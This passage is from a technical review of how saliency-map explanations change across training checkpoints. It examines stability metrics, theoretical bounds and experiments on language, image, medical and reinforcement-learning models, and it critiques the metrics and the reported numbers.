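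The experiments used DistilBERT and MiniLM, two compact language models. One task, SST-2, is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The other, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Dhayalkar repeated each five-epoch run with three seeds and used a window of two. A second set of runs added the planted markers to the training texts. The RSP was epoch 3 in all eight settings. These are the average validation accuracies, in per cent:

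| Model and task | Ordinary training, epoch 3 | Ordinary training, peak | With markers, epoch 3 | With markers, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.21 | 91.21 | 88.03 | 89.87 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.08 | 88.91 | 83.51 | 84.56 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.40 | 92.09 | 89.68 | 90.63 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.16 | 91.39 | 88.55 | 88.82 |

Dhayalkar concludes that the explanations stabilise early, no later than when accuracy levels off. But with these settings, the formula gives epoch 3 for any run in which drift falls steadily.

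Five epochs give four drift values, and a steady fall means *D*₂ > *D*₃ > *D*₄ > *D*₅. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, so τ = (*D*₃ + *D*₄)/2. At epoch 2, the window average is (*D*₂ + *D*₃)/2, which is above τ because *D*₂ is larger than *D*₄. At epoch 3, the window average is (*D*₃ + *D*₄)/2, which equals τ, so the condition holds.

The RSP does not depend on the overall size of the drift. Drift values of 0.40, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 give an RSP of epoch 3, and so do 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, although rankings at neighbouring epochs in the second run are still only weakly related. Epoch 3 qualifies only because the formula accepts an average equal to the median. If the average had to be strictly below the median, the RSP would be epoch 4. The paper's verbal definition would also give epoch 4, because it requires drift to stay below the threshold for *w* consecutive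 epochs and *D*₃ is above the median.

For longer runs with steadily falling drift, the RSP comes about halfway through, at epoch 6 of 10 or epoch 11 of 21. Extending a run from five epochs to ten would therefore move the RSP from epoch 3 to epoch 6, even though the first five epochs are identical. The threshold also depends on the drift at the last epoch, so nobody can compute the RSP until training has finished, and using it for early stopping means going back to an earlier checkpoint.

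The eight identical results show that the maps changed relatively quickly at first, but not that they had stopped changing by epoch 3. The first two drift values must have averaged more than the median, or epoch 2 would have qualified.

Going back to epoch 3 would also have lowered accuracy somewhat. In ordinary training, accuracy at epoch 3 was 0.23 to 1.00 percentage points below the peak. The largest gap, for DistilBERT on SST-2, means about 11% more errors. Part of the gap is luck, since the peak is the best of several results on the same validation texts.

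Dhayalkar suggests that stopping near the RSP could preserve or improve performance on unusual data, but the experiments do not test this, and a note left in the paper proposes removing the claim. The runs with markers provide a little evidence against it. Accuracy on their marker-free validation texts measures how well the model does without the shortcut. The gap in this accuracy between epoch 3 and the peak was larger than in ordinary training in all four comparisons, although for MiniLM on QNLI it was only 0.04 points larger.

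A better rule would use the full matrix and take its threshold from outside the run, such as from the repeat-run agreement or the agreement between maps of different inputs. The maps have settled from a given epoch if every pair of checkpoints from that epoch on agrees above the threshold. The rule needs a minimum of perhaps three or four checkpoints, because the last checkpoint on its own would always pass. With a threshold of 0.90 and a minimum of three checkpoints, the maps in the five-epoch matrix above settle at epoch 3, while those in the run with drift values near 0.8 never settle.

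Dhayalkar acknowledges that longer runs may have several stable phases, which a single epoch cannot describe. These phases would appear as separate blocks in the matrix.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues summarise a run with a score instead of an epoch. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) has versions for several kinds of disturbance. The version for checkpoints averages the successive distances for one input over *K* checkpoints, then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

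$$\Delta_M(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}d\big(E_k(x),E_{k+1}(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{ERI\text{-}M}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta_M(x)}$$

If the distance *d* is one minus Spearman's correlation, unrelated maps score 0.5, and even completely reversed rankings score 0.33. The average distance for one input is 1 divided by the index, minus 1, so an index of 0.95 means an average distance of about 0.05.

Applying this conversion to the average drift over several inputs doesn't generally give their average index. For two inputs with drifts of 0 and 2, converting the average drift gives an index of 0.5, while averaging the two indices gives 0.67.

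The choice of distance matters even more. For checkpoints, the appendix lists the mean absolute difference between the maps, divided by the length of the first map (the square root of the sum of its squared scores). This distance shrinks as the number of features grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so two unrelated maps of equal length with normally distributed scores would differ by only about 0.02 per value, giving an index of 0.98. Sengupta and colleagues report an index of 0.9868 for integrated gradients on a CIFAR-10 network and describe the maps as stable. If they used the listed distance, their index is barely higher than the one expected for unrelated maps.

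Their main table of results has another problem. These are some of the values it lists as drift between checkpoints, for data on brain activity, movements recorded by smartphones and electricity demand:

| Method | Brain activity | Phone movements | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.6824 | 0.3227 | 0.9309 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.8412 | −0.2885 | 0.5587 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.9680 | 0.7824 | 0.9250 |
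| Random scores | 0.6016 | 0.4313 | 0.4441 |

Drift is a distance, so it cannot be negative, and a drift of −0.2885 would give an index of 1.41, above the maximum of 1. The other values also look odd as drifts, because they would make random scores more stable than integrated gradients on two of the three data sets.

The column may instead contain reliability scores, which parts of the appendix calculate as one minus drift and which can be negative. In that case, DeepSHAP's drift on the phone data is 1.29, and random scores are the least reliable of the four methods on the brain and electricity data, as one would expect. This is only a guess, and the two readings rank the methods in opposite orders, so the column is poor evidence for either ranking.

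The index also gives a perfect score to an explanation that never changes. Sengupta and colleagues demonstrate this with a constant explanation, which assigns the same scores whatever the input or network. On the time-series version of the index, this explanation scored 1, but its top features had no predictive value (*R*² of −0.0002). Gradient × input scored only 0.21, yet its top features predicted well (*R*² of 0.87).

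They conclude that an explanation must be reliable to be useful, but that reliability alone is not enough, and they recommend combining the index with a test of usefulness. The constant explanation supports the claim that reliability is not enough. The result for gradient × input is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability is necessary, since the least stable explanation in that comparison was also the most useful.

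### Choosing a checkpoint by the stability of its maps

A stability score for a whole run does not identify which checkpoint to use. The simulated electricity test by Sengupta and colleagues gives little guidance on that choice, because the checkpoint selected by their index also had the lowest loss.

Scoring each checkpoint by its agreement with its neighbours favours checkpoints saved when the learning rate was close to zero. A fairer approach starts with the checkpoints whose accuracy is within the margin of error of the best, then uses the full matrix to pick the one whose maps agree most with those of the rest of the group. If epochs 3 to 5 in the example matrix were equally accurate, this approach would select epoch 4, but its average agreement of 0.950 is too close to the 0.945 of the other two to justify preferring it.

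Testing whether such a rule helps would require many training runs in which the most stable checkpoint is not the most accurate one. Comparing the two checkpoints on fresh data, including data from a new hospital or a later year, would show whether stable maps are worth any loss of validation accuracy.

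## What studies have found when they followed maps through training

When the explanation method is deterministic and its settings are fixed, only a change in the weights can change a saliency map between checkpoints. Meyer and colleagues worked out a limit on how much a given change in the weights can alter a map. They were interested in lenders that update a model on newer data, but the first half of their result applies to any two checkpoints.

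### A limit on how far maps can move

Their proof covers the simplest saliency map, the gradient of the output *f* with respect to the input *x*. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big\|\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)\big\|\;\le\;L\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|$$

Here *L* measures how fast the gradient map changes as the weights change, averaged over the inputs and along the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. If *L* is 0.05 and the weights move a distance of 2, the maps differ by at most 0.1 on average.

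The second step limits how far the weights move when the training data change from *D*₁ to *D*₂:

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{L_x\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C$$

The distance *d* comes from pairing each old example with a new one so that the pairs are as close as possible. *L*ₓ is the limit on how fast the loss, the error that training minimises, can change with the input. γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *C* is small if the model fits both data sets about equally well.

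If the data have changed little, the old weights still have a fairly low loss on the new data. Weight decay makes the loss surface at least as steep as a bowl of known shape, so weights with a fairly low loss cannot be far from the minimum. The argument assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and that training reaches a unique minimum.

Checkpoints from one run share the same data, so *d* is zero and the main term disappears. The same argument still gives a limit if the final weights θ_T are at the minimum:

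$$\|\theta_t-\theta_T\|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ell(\theta_t)-\ell(\theta_T)}{\gamma}}$$

The loss ℓ includes the weight-decay penalty. With γ = 0.001, a checkpoint whose loss is 0.01 above the minimum could be up to 3.2 away from the final weights. This limit is loose, since the weights moved only 1.53 when Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned one of their networks on new data with the same γ. They present the theory as a guide to which training choices help, not as a source of numerical estimates.

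The limit also works in one direction only, because the weights can move a long way without changing the maps. In a network with ReLU units, for example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every output and every gradient map the same.

A small change in the gradients can also change their ranks a lot, because near-ties can swap places. The proof also assumes that gradients vary smoothly with the weights, but in a ReLU network, a tiny update can switch a unit on for an input and make the gradient for that input jump. Sengupta and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for integrated gradients, under a similar smoothness condition. Neither result covers Grad-CAM or LIME.

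### Tests on tables of data

To test the theory, Meyer and colleagues trained small networks on three datasets: national life expectancy from the World Health Organization (WHO, 18 features), loan applications (HELOC, 23 features) and personal incomes (Adult, 6 features). For the WHO data, they compared a network trained on the years before 2012 with one trained on all years. For the other two, they added random noise to the training data.

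These are some of the average changes for the WHO data. Softplus is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Second network | Activation | Weight decay | Weight change | Gradient change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the first | ReLU | 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuned from the first | Softplus | 0.001 | 1.23 | 0.070 |
| Retrained from scratch | ReLU | 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| Retrained from scratch | Softplus | 0.001 | 1.97 | 0.076 |
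| Retrained from scratch | ReLU | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.003 |

Smoother activations and stronger weight decay both reduced the change in gradients, as the theory predicts. Retraining moved the weights more than twice as far as fine-tuning did but changed the gradients only about a quarter more, so measuring the distance between two checkpoints' weights is a poor substitute for comparing their maps.

The result in the last row is also weaker than it looks. Raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the gradient change by 98%, but sign agreement among the top features rose only from 0.64 to 0.73. Stronger weight decay probably made all the gradients smaller, which shrinks the distance between two maps even if their patterns differ as much as before.

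The top-5 results compare four explanation methods on retrained ReLU networks. The first number in each cell is sign agreement, and the second is the share of cases in which all five features and their signs stayed the same:

| Method | WHO | HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.61 / 0.03 | 0.55 / 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.59 / 0.06 | 0.66 / 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.61 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.09 |

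Sign agreement by chance would be 0.14 for WHO and 0.11 for HELOC. Adult is less useful here because any two sets of five features out of six share at least four.

For every method except SmoothGrad, an applicant would almost never have received the same five reasons from the updated model. But for LIME and KernelSHAP, some of the disagreement may come from random sampling. Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's instability mostly to the number of samples they used, but they don't report how closely repeated runs on the same model agree, which would separate the effect of sampling from that of the model update.

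With SmoothGrad, most explanations kept all five features but a few lost most of them, which the averages don't show. If 90% of cases keep all five, an average of 0.94 means that the other 10% keep only about two on average.

Meyer and colleagues came closer to following a training run. They started networks from the original network's random initial weights, trained them on noisy HELOC data, and compared their maps at every epoch with those of the finished original. Higher learning rates and smaller batches made the maps less similar. Reducing the learning rate faster made them more similar, but the fastest reduction stopped training after about 20 epochs, which explains some of the similarity.

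Training the original network for longer also lowered the agreement. The retrained networks' maps were most like the original's at around epoch 20 of their own training, whether the original had trained for 20 epochs or 60. With the 60-epoch original, the maps then moved apart. Comparing checkpoints with the final one from the same run would not reveal this, because the final checkpoint's agreement with itself is always 1.

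They also tried LIME and SHAP on models made of decision trees, with mixed results. Explanations of random forests, which average many trees, were generally much more stable than those of single trees.

### Smoothing and adversarial training

SmoothGrad did well in these tests because its averaging evens out sharp local differences. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) prove a limit on how much a gradient map can depend on any one training example. The limit falls with more training data and rises with more training steps. For SmoothGrad, it also falls as the added noise gets stronger, and approaches zero when the noise is very strong.

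A map that never changes is also useless, so they prove a second limit, which grows in proportion to the noise, on how far the smoothed map can be from the original gradient map. They call closeness to the original "fidelity", but the original is not necessarily the better explanation. It describes how the network responds to infinitely small changes in the input, while the smoothed map describes the network's average response over a wider neighbourhood.

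In their experiments, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the maps of the same test images:

| Method | SSIM | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 IoU | Top-500 IoU, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

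Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap of the top 500 pixels for the first two methods. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.005, so even the lowest overlap shows some relation between the maps. Grad-CAM's SSIM is far higher than the others', but its top-500 overlap is not, which suggests that the high SSIM is due in large part to the smoothness of its maps.

These networks were trained on different data, so the numbers do not show how closely neighbouring checkpoints would agree. The effect of smoothing should still apply to checkpoints.

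One can also change the network instead of the explanation. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to make the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 1,000 test images per data set in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026). The maps of adversarially trained networks changed less when random noise was added to the images.

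A second measure, relative output stability, gave the opposite result. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so a high value means the map changed a lot while the logits changed little. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised it from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion-MNIST, from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10, and from 5.56 to 5.60 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training lowered the values to 8.56, 4.36 and 5.57.

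Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the output barely changes. However, the ratio of map change to logit change can rise even when the map becomes more stable, because adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, which makes the denominator smaller. For example, if it halves the change in the logits and cuts the change in the map by 40%, the ratio rises by 20%. Reporting the two changes separately would show whether the map had become less stable.

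Their experiments alter the inputs of finished networks, so it is an open question whether adversarial training also reduces drift between checkpoints. The theory of Meyer and colleagues gives some reason to expect that it does, since their limit on weight changes is lower for networks that are less sensitive to their inputs. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.9% to 80.5%.

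### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting provide the most detailed comparison of two checkpoints from the same run, epochs 8 and 19. Between those epochs, they unfroze every layer except the normalisation layers.

They made maps with two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a weight based on higher-order gradients. They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and used the cells above 0.2 as the mask for IoU. The last column shows how much the map's entropy rose between the epochs, and a positive number means the attribution spread out.

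| Method | Network | IoU | Pearson | Change in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | +0.024 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | +0.050 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | +0.136 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 | +0.049 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 | −0.275 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 | +0.516 |

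When the models are ranked by IoU, InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 swap places between Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, and ResNet50V2 is last under both. Elangovan and Ting base their argument on this swap. But under both methods, the order is reversed when the models are ranked by Pearson's correlation instead. ResNet50V2, which they describe as failing universally, then ranks highest.

The low cut-off of 0.2 may produce large masks, which could explain part of this. Two unrelated masks that each covered 87% of the image would have an IoU of about 0.777, the same as InceptionV3's under LayerCAM. Elangovan and Ting do not report the mask sizes, so this is a guess.

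Changes in mask size also affect IoU. An entropy increase of 0.516 bits corresponds to a map spread over about 1.43 times as many cells. If ResNet50V2's mask grew by the same factor and still covered all of its old area, the IoU would be 1/1.43, or 0.70. The observed IoU of 0.383 is much lower, so growth probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A percentile cut-off would remove the effect of mask size. Elangovan and Ting describe the entropy increase as extreme concentration, but by their own formula it means the maps became more diffuse.

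The swap between the top two networks also depends heavily on one class. Under LayerCAM, these are the IoU scores by class, with the weight of each class in the final average:

| Class | Weight | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.806 | 0.833 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.774 | 0.711 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.775 | 0.617 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.720 | 0.825 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

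Tuberculosis contributes 0.083 to InceptionV3's lead, more than the whole lead of 0.078. The two models' unweighted averages over the other four classes are nearly equal, at 0.767 and 0.766. DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is more robust, because InceptionV3's IoU for COVID-19 falls to 0.404 while DenseNet201's stays at 0.818.

The networks were also less evenly matched at epoch 8 than in their final accuracy. At that stage, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.767 for InceptionV3, 0.935 for DenseNet201 and 0.911 for ResNet50V2. The filter keeps only images that InceptionV3 already classified correctly at epoch 8, but the network still had much more to learn than the other two.

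Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method or testing several. They compare it to claiming statistical significance without naming the test. They also answer three objections:

- **One well-chosen method is enough.** They reply that no accepted criteria exist for matching a method to a network, and that a good score under one method can hide a poor score under another.
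- **Explanations may change as long as predictions stay accurate.** They reply that doctors need to trust the explanation as well, and that a map that moves to a different part of the lung undermines this trust.
- **Different methods measure different things, so they should disagree.** They partly agree, and take it as a further reason not to generalise from one method.

The last reply is the most convincing. It applies equally to the choice of agreement score, which changes their ranking more than the choice of saliency method does. But their evidence on methods is narrow, because LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are similar and both use the same layer.

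They want journals to require at least two methods, and regulators to fix the method when they approve a medical device. They also propose scoring networks by their average IoU over the methods minus its variance, and report that DenseNet201 ranks first with 0.736, ahead of InceptionV3 with 0.675. Applying their formula to the IoUs in the table instead gives 0.694 for DenseNet201 and 0.706 for InceptionV3, which reverses the order. The variances are too small to affect the ranking, so this score would not penalise dependence on the method as they intend.

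### Do the best methods stay the best?

Anyone who follows maps through training has to pick an explanation method, and the best choice might differ between checkpoints. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, as part of a benchmark called Meta-Rank. They ranked eight methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, by removing pixels in order of their scores and measuring how fast the network's accuracy fell. If a method finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall quickly when its top-scored pixels are removed first and slowly when its bottom-scored pixels are.

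Researchers repeated the ranking at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200 for a ResNet-18 trained on aerial and satellite photographs. Whichever pixels they removed first, the rankings at epochs 100 and 150 differed from the final one in one respect. The ranking at epoch 50 differed slightly more.

The rankings were far less consistent between networks and data sets. Duan and colleagues call a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong. Only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between data sets exceeded that threshold, and none of the nine between the two removal orders did.

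A method chosen by this test at one late checkpoint is probably also a good choice for the others in the same run, but not for a different network. The result does not show that the maps agree, because all eight methods could give very different maps at epochs 50 and 200 and still keep their order in the test. The earliest checkpoint also came a quarter of the way through training, after the period when networks usually change fastest.

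### Following where the attribution goes

Other studies track a property of the maps through training instead of comparing the maps directly. *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks* (Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues) tracked the overall size and entropy of Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. LRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.

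They conclude that uncertainty about the attributions falls during training, whether or not the network generalises well. However, entropy measures how spread out a map is, and a concentrated map can still be wrong or move from one place to another. The values for Grad-CAM were too volatile to give significant results, although Grad-CAM scores highly in tests that compare whole maps. One possible reason is that the size of the values in a Grad-CAM map depends on the scale of the activations and gradients, which does not affect correlation.

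Knowing where the attribution should end up makes such trends easier to interpret. In Howard and colleagues' elliptic-curve network, the attribution settled on the small primes, where mathematicians had already found a pattern called murmurations in averages of numbers computed from these curves. This agreement is better evidence for the final map than the map's stability would be.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) go further by testing whether the attribution predicts behaviour. They studied agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error from rewards. For each of several Atari games, they labelled the objects, such as the ball and the paddle, on a fixed set of screens. At regular points in training, they added up the LRP scores within each object to get its share of the attribution.

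In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Agents trained with four algorithms all first shifted attribution from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their results improved much. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted attribution back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of it. The bricks' share stayed near 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

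Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their points, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference between the algorithms also appeared with three other saliency methods. The colour test is stronger evidence than any agreement score in the studies above, because it shows that the attributed feature affected what the agents did.

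Beylier and colleagues found a similar link in a version of Pong with two balls. Some attribution remained on a second ball that earned no reward, and in separate trials the agents sometimes went after it. An experiment with a simulated human arm is harder to interpret. Buttons received more attribution in agents that had to press moving buttons than in agents with fixed ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents with fixed buttons relied too much on the arm's position. But the agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, so they may have been at an earlier stage of learning.

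Adding up the scores by object requires someone to label the objects, and an average over 50 screens can hide opposite changes on different screens, as any average map can. This method also misses movement within an object, such as from one row of bricks to another. A rank correlation between checkpoints on the same screens would detect that movement, while the object shares would show whether the attribution had left the bricks altogether.

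## Interpreting high and low agreement

High agreement between checkpoints is not always a good sign. The DQN agents' saliency maps of Breakout changed during training because the agents came to depend on the bricks, and a method that gave the same map throughout would not have shown this. Researchers disagree about when a map should stay the same.

### The case for stability and the case for change

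People who ask for stability are usually thinking of those who use the explanations. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) argues that if an explanation method is to guide operational decisions, its overall ranking of features should not change materially after retraining. *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (2020) enforces stability during training. Its networks learn one task after another, and an extra penalty keeps the saliency maps for old tasks from drifting. This penalty makes sense for a network that already does the old task well, but not for the first epochs of training.

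Daroya and colleagues want maps to change as well. Their measure, COSE, has two parts. Consistency is the average SSIM between the maps of an original and an altered picture when the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the prediction does:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{M}\Big[\sum_{(x,h)} d\big(\Phi(f,x),\Phi(f,h(x))\big)+\sum_{(x,g)} d\big(\Phi(f,x),g^{-1}(\Phi(f,g(x)))\big)+\sum_{(x,f')} d\big(\Phi(f,x),\Phi(f',x)\big)\Big]$$

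Φ(*f*, *x*) is the map of picture *x* for network *f*, and *d* is one minus SSIM. The alteration *h* changes the picture's colours or sharpness, while *g* flips, shifts or rotates the picture, and *g*⁻¹ undoes this on the map. In the last sum, *f*′ is another checkpoint of the network. The sums include only the *M* cases in which the prediction changes.

The checkpoints come from ordinary training runs, in which a network changes as it would for a typical user. Daroya and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict how a saliency map should respond if the weights are instead randomised by hand.

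COSE is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and consistency, 2 × sensitivity × consistency / (sensitivity + consistency). A map that never changes has a sensitivity of 0, and a map of pure noise has a consistency near 0, so both have a COSE of about 0.

The COSE study tested seven saliency methods on eight kinds of network and five data sets. Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 65% of the 40 combinations of network and data set, and its average COSE was 64.66%. BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image, averaged 63.23%, ordinary integrated gradients 61.33% and LIME 60.11%. Every method scored higher on average for transformers than for convolutional networks.

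It helps to compare these scores with that of a method whose maps have the same average SSIM, *s*, whether or not the prediction changes. Its consistency is *s* and its sensitivity is 1 − *s*, so its COSE is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which cannot exceed 50%. Grad-CAM's average COSE is above 50%, but its score for ResNet50 on CUB200, a set of bird photographs, is 44.01%. Even a score above 50% may not mean that the maps respond to changes in the prediction, because stronger alterations tend to change both the map and the prediction.

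The bird photographs also show that a saliency map need not change whenever the prediction does. Two species may differ only in the colour of one patch of feathers. A classifier could then change its prediction from one species to the other while relying on the same patch, and an unchanged map would be correct.

Daroya and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's map with the final one. For Grad-CAM and LIME, similarity rose with the checkpoint's accuracy, which they take as a sign that these maps reflect learning. But accuracy and similarity to the final map both tend to rise towards the end of a run, so they would probably correlate even if neither affected the other.

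### Combining the two demands

The consistency component of COSE only makes comparisons across images, so it does not detect changes between checkpoints. A saliency method could change every map at every epoch while the model's predictions stayed the same, and its COSE score would not fall.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, fill this gap for separately trained networks. They trained five networks on different parts of the same data and measured the distance between two networks' maps of the same image. They sorted the distances by whether both networks were right or only one was, and ignored images that both got wrong. Their score, ReCo, measures how well a threshold γ separates the two groups:

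$$\text{ReCo}=\max_\gamma\big[P(\text{both right}\mid \text{distance}\le\gamma)+P(\text{one right}\mid \text{distance}>\gamma)\big]-1$$

For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM scored 0.64 and integrated gradients 0.11. For networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, they scored 0.67 and 0.60, respectively. A low score can therefore be due to the network as much as the method.

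On ImageNet, multiplying the gradient by the image raised a separate stability score from 0.40 to 0.50 but lowered ReCo from 0.20 to 0.17. The maps probably became more alike because each now contained the image.

Agreement between checkpoints can also be averaged separately for images whose prediction changed and images whose prediction stayed the same. Both maps of an image should explain the same class. Suppose that 450 of 500 images keep their prediction between two epochs. Method A has an average agreement of 0.85 on those images and 0.45 on the other 50, while method B has 0.85 and 0.84. Method B looks more stable overall, but only method A's maps change much more when the prediction changes.

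ReCo needs two changes for this purpose. Fel and colleagues measure distance as one minus the absolute value of Spearman's correlation, which treats a completely reversed ranking as identical. ReCo also depends on the sizes of the two groups, and few images change their prediction late in training. A simpler measure is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a changed prediction has more drift than one with an unchanged prediction. This probability is 0.5 when drift is unrelated to whether the prediction changed.

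### What can cause high agreement

The most welcome cause is settled evidence: the network keeps relying on the same features, and the maps show it.

Another possible cause of high agreement is a method that hardly responds to what the network has learned. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance under all three training conditions, and the most in networks trained without watermarks. The researchers then retrained with the same pictures recoded so that dark pixels had the large values. Accuracy was about the same, but GradientSHAP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Its maps had followed the size of the pixel values, which are the same at every checkpoint.

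High agreement can also occur when the network has learned a stable shortcut. In that case, the saliency method works and the evidence the network uses has stopped changing between checkpoints, but the network relies on something it should not.

In Dhayalkar's experiment, markers planted in about 80% of the training texts created such a shortcut. The Reasoning Stabilization Point was epoch 3 with or without them, so it did not expose the shortcut. The marker's average share of the attribution did, but only because Dhayalkar knew which token to suspect:

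$$M_t=\mathbb{E}_{x\in P_{\text{spur}}}\Big[\sum_{j:\,w_j=s(x)}\tilde E_t(x)_j\Big]$$

Here *P*ₛₚᵤᵣ is the set of training texts with markers, *s*(*x*) is the marker in text *x*, and *Ẽ* is the rescaled map at epoch *t*. The drift curve could not have shown attribution on the marker, because it was computed from 500 validation texts that contained no markers.

The marker's share peaked near the stabilisation epoch, so someone who stopped training then because the explanations looked stable would have chosen a checkpoint where the shortcut was close to its most prominent.

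Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much saliency maps help when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, some of them on data in which a hospital tag marked one age group. When a test image contained the tag, integrated-gradients maps from the networks that relied on it resembled an ideal map of the tag alone, with an SSIM of 0.67. But maps from networks that did not rely on the tag also highlighted it, with an SSIM of 0.46.

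A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Dhayalkar's experiment needs the same control, because an unfamiliar token at the start of a text might also receive a large share of attribution in a model trained without markers.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. With SmoothGrad maps, participants did not conclusively reject a classifier that relied on a shortcut, even after a warning about possible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. But agreement between checkpoints is a poor way to detect them, since a shortcut that the model learns early and keeps throughout training produces no drift.

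### What can cause low agreement

Sampling noise is the first thing to rule out, because checking for it requires only repeat runs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs per data set and estimated the distribution of every feature's score. Their measure of the distance between two of these distributions is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If both are normal with standard deviation σ, the distance is 0.55 when their means are σ apart and 0.81 when they are 2σ apart.

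They call an explanation *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top features whose distributions all stay further apart than a chosen threshold. This gives a sensible upper limit for *k* in a top-k comparison, because the order of lower-ranked features is uncertain even at a single checkpoint. For a random forest on two of their four data sets, SHAP had a larger *k* than LIME for every input. On heart-disease data, the two methods were closer.

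Redundant features can also lower agreement. Suppose a model adds up three contributions, and its first two inputs are always equal:

| Feature | Score, epoch 8 | Score, epoch 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 (always equal to 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Spearman's correlation is −1, even though the model gives the same output at both epochs for every input that can occur. It is better to compare the sum of the first two features' scores, which is 1.0 at both epochs. Similarly, an axiom from Sengupta and colleagues states that as two features become redundant, merging their scores should give the same explanation as merging the features themselves.

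*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no method can rank correlated features both faithfully and consistently across separately trained models, unless it allows ties. Equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. In a survey of 77 data sets, 68% had unstable rankings. In the paper's example, a credit model uses an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, and either feature can rank higher in about half of 20 retrainings.

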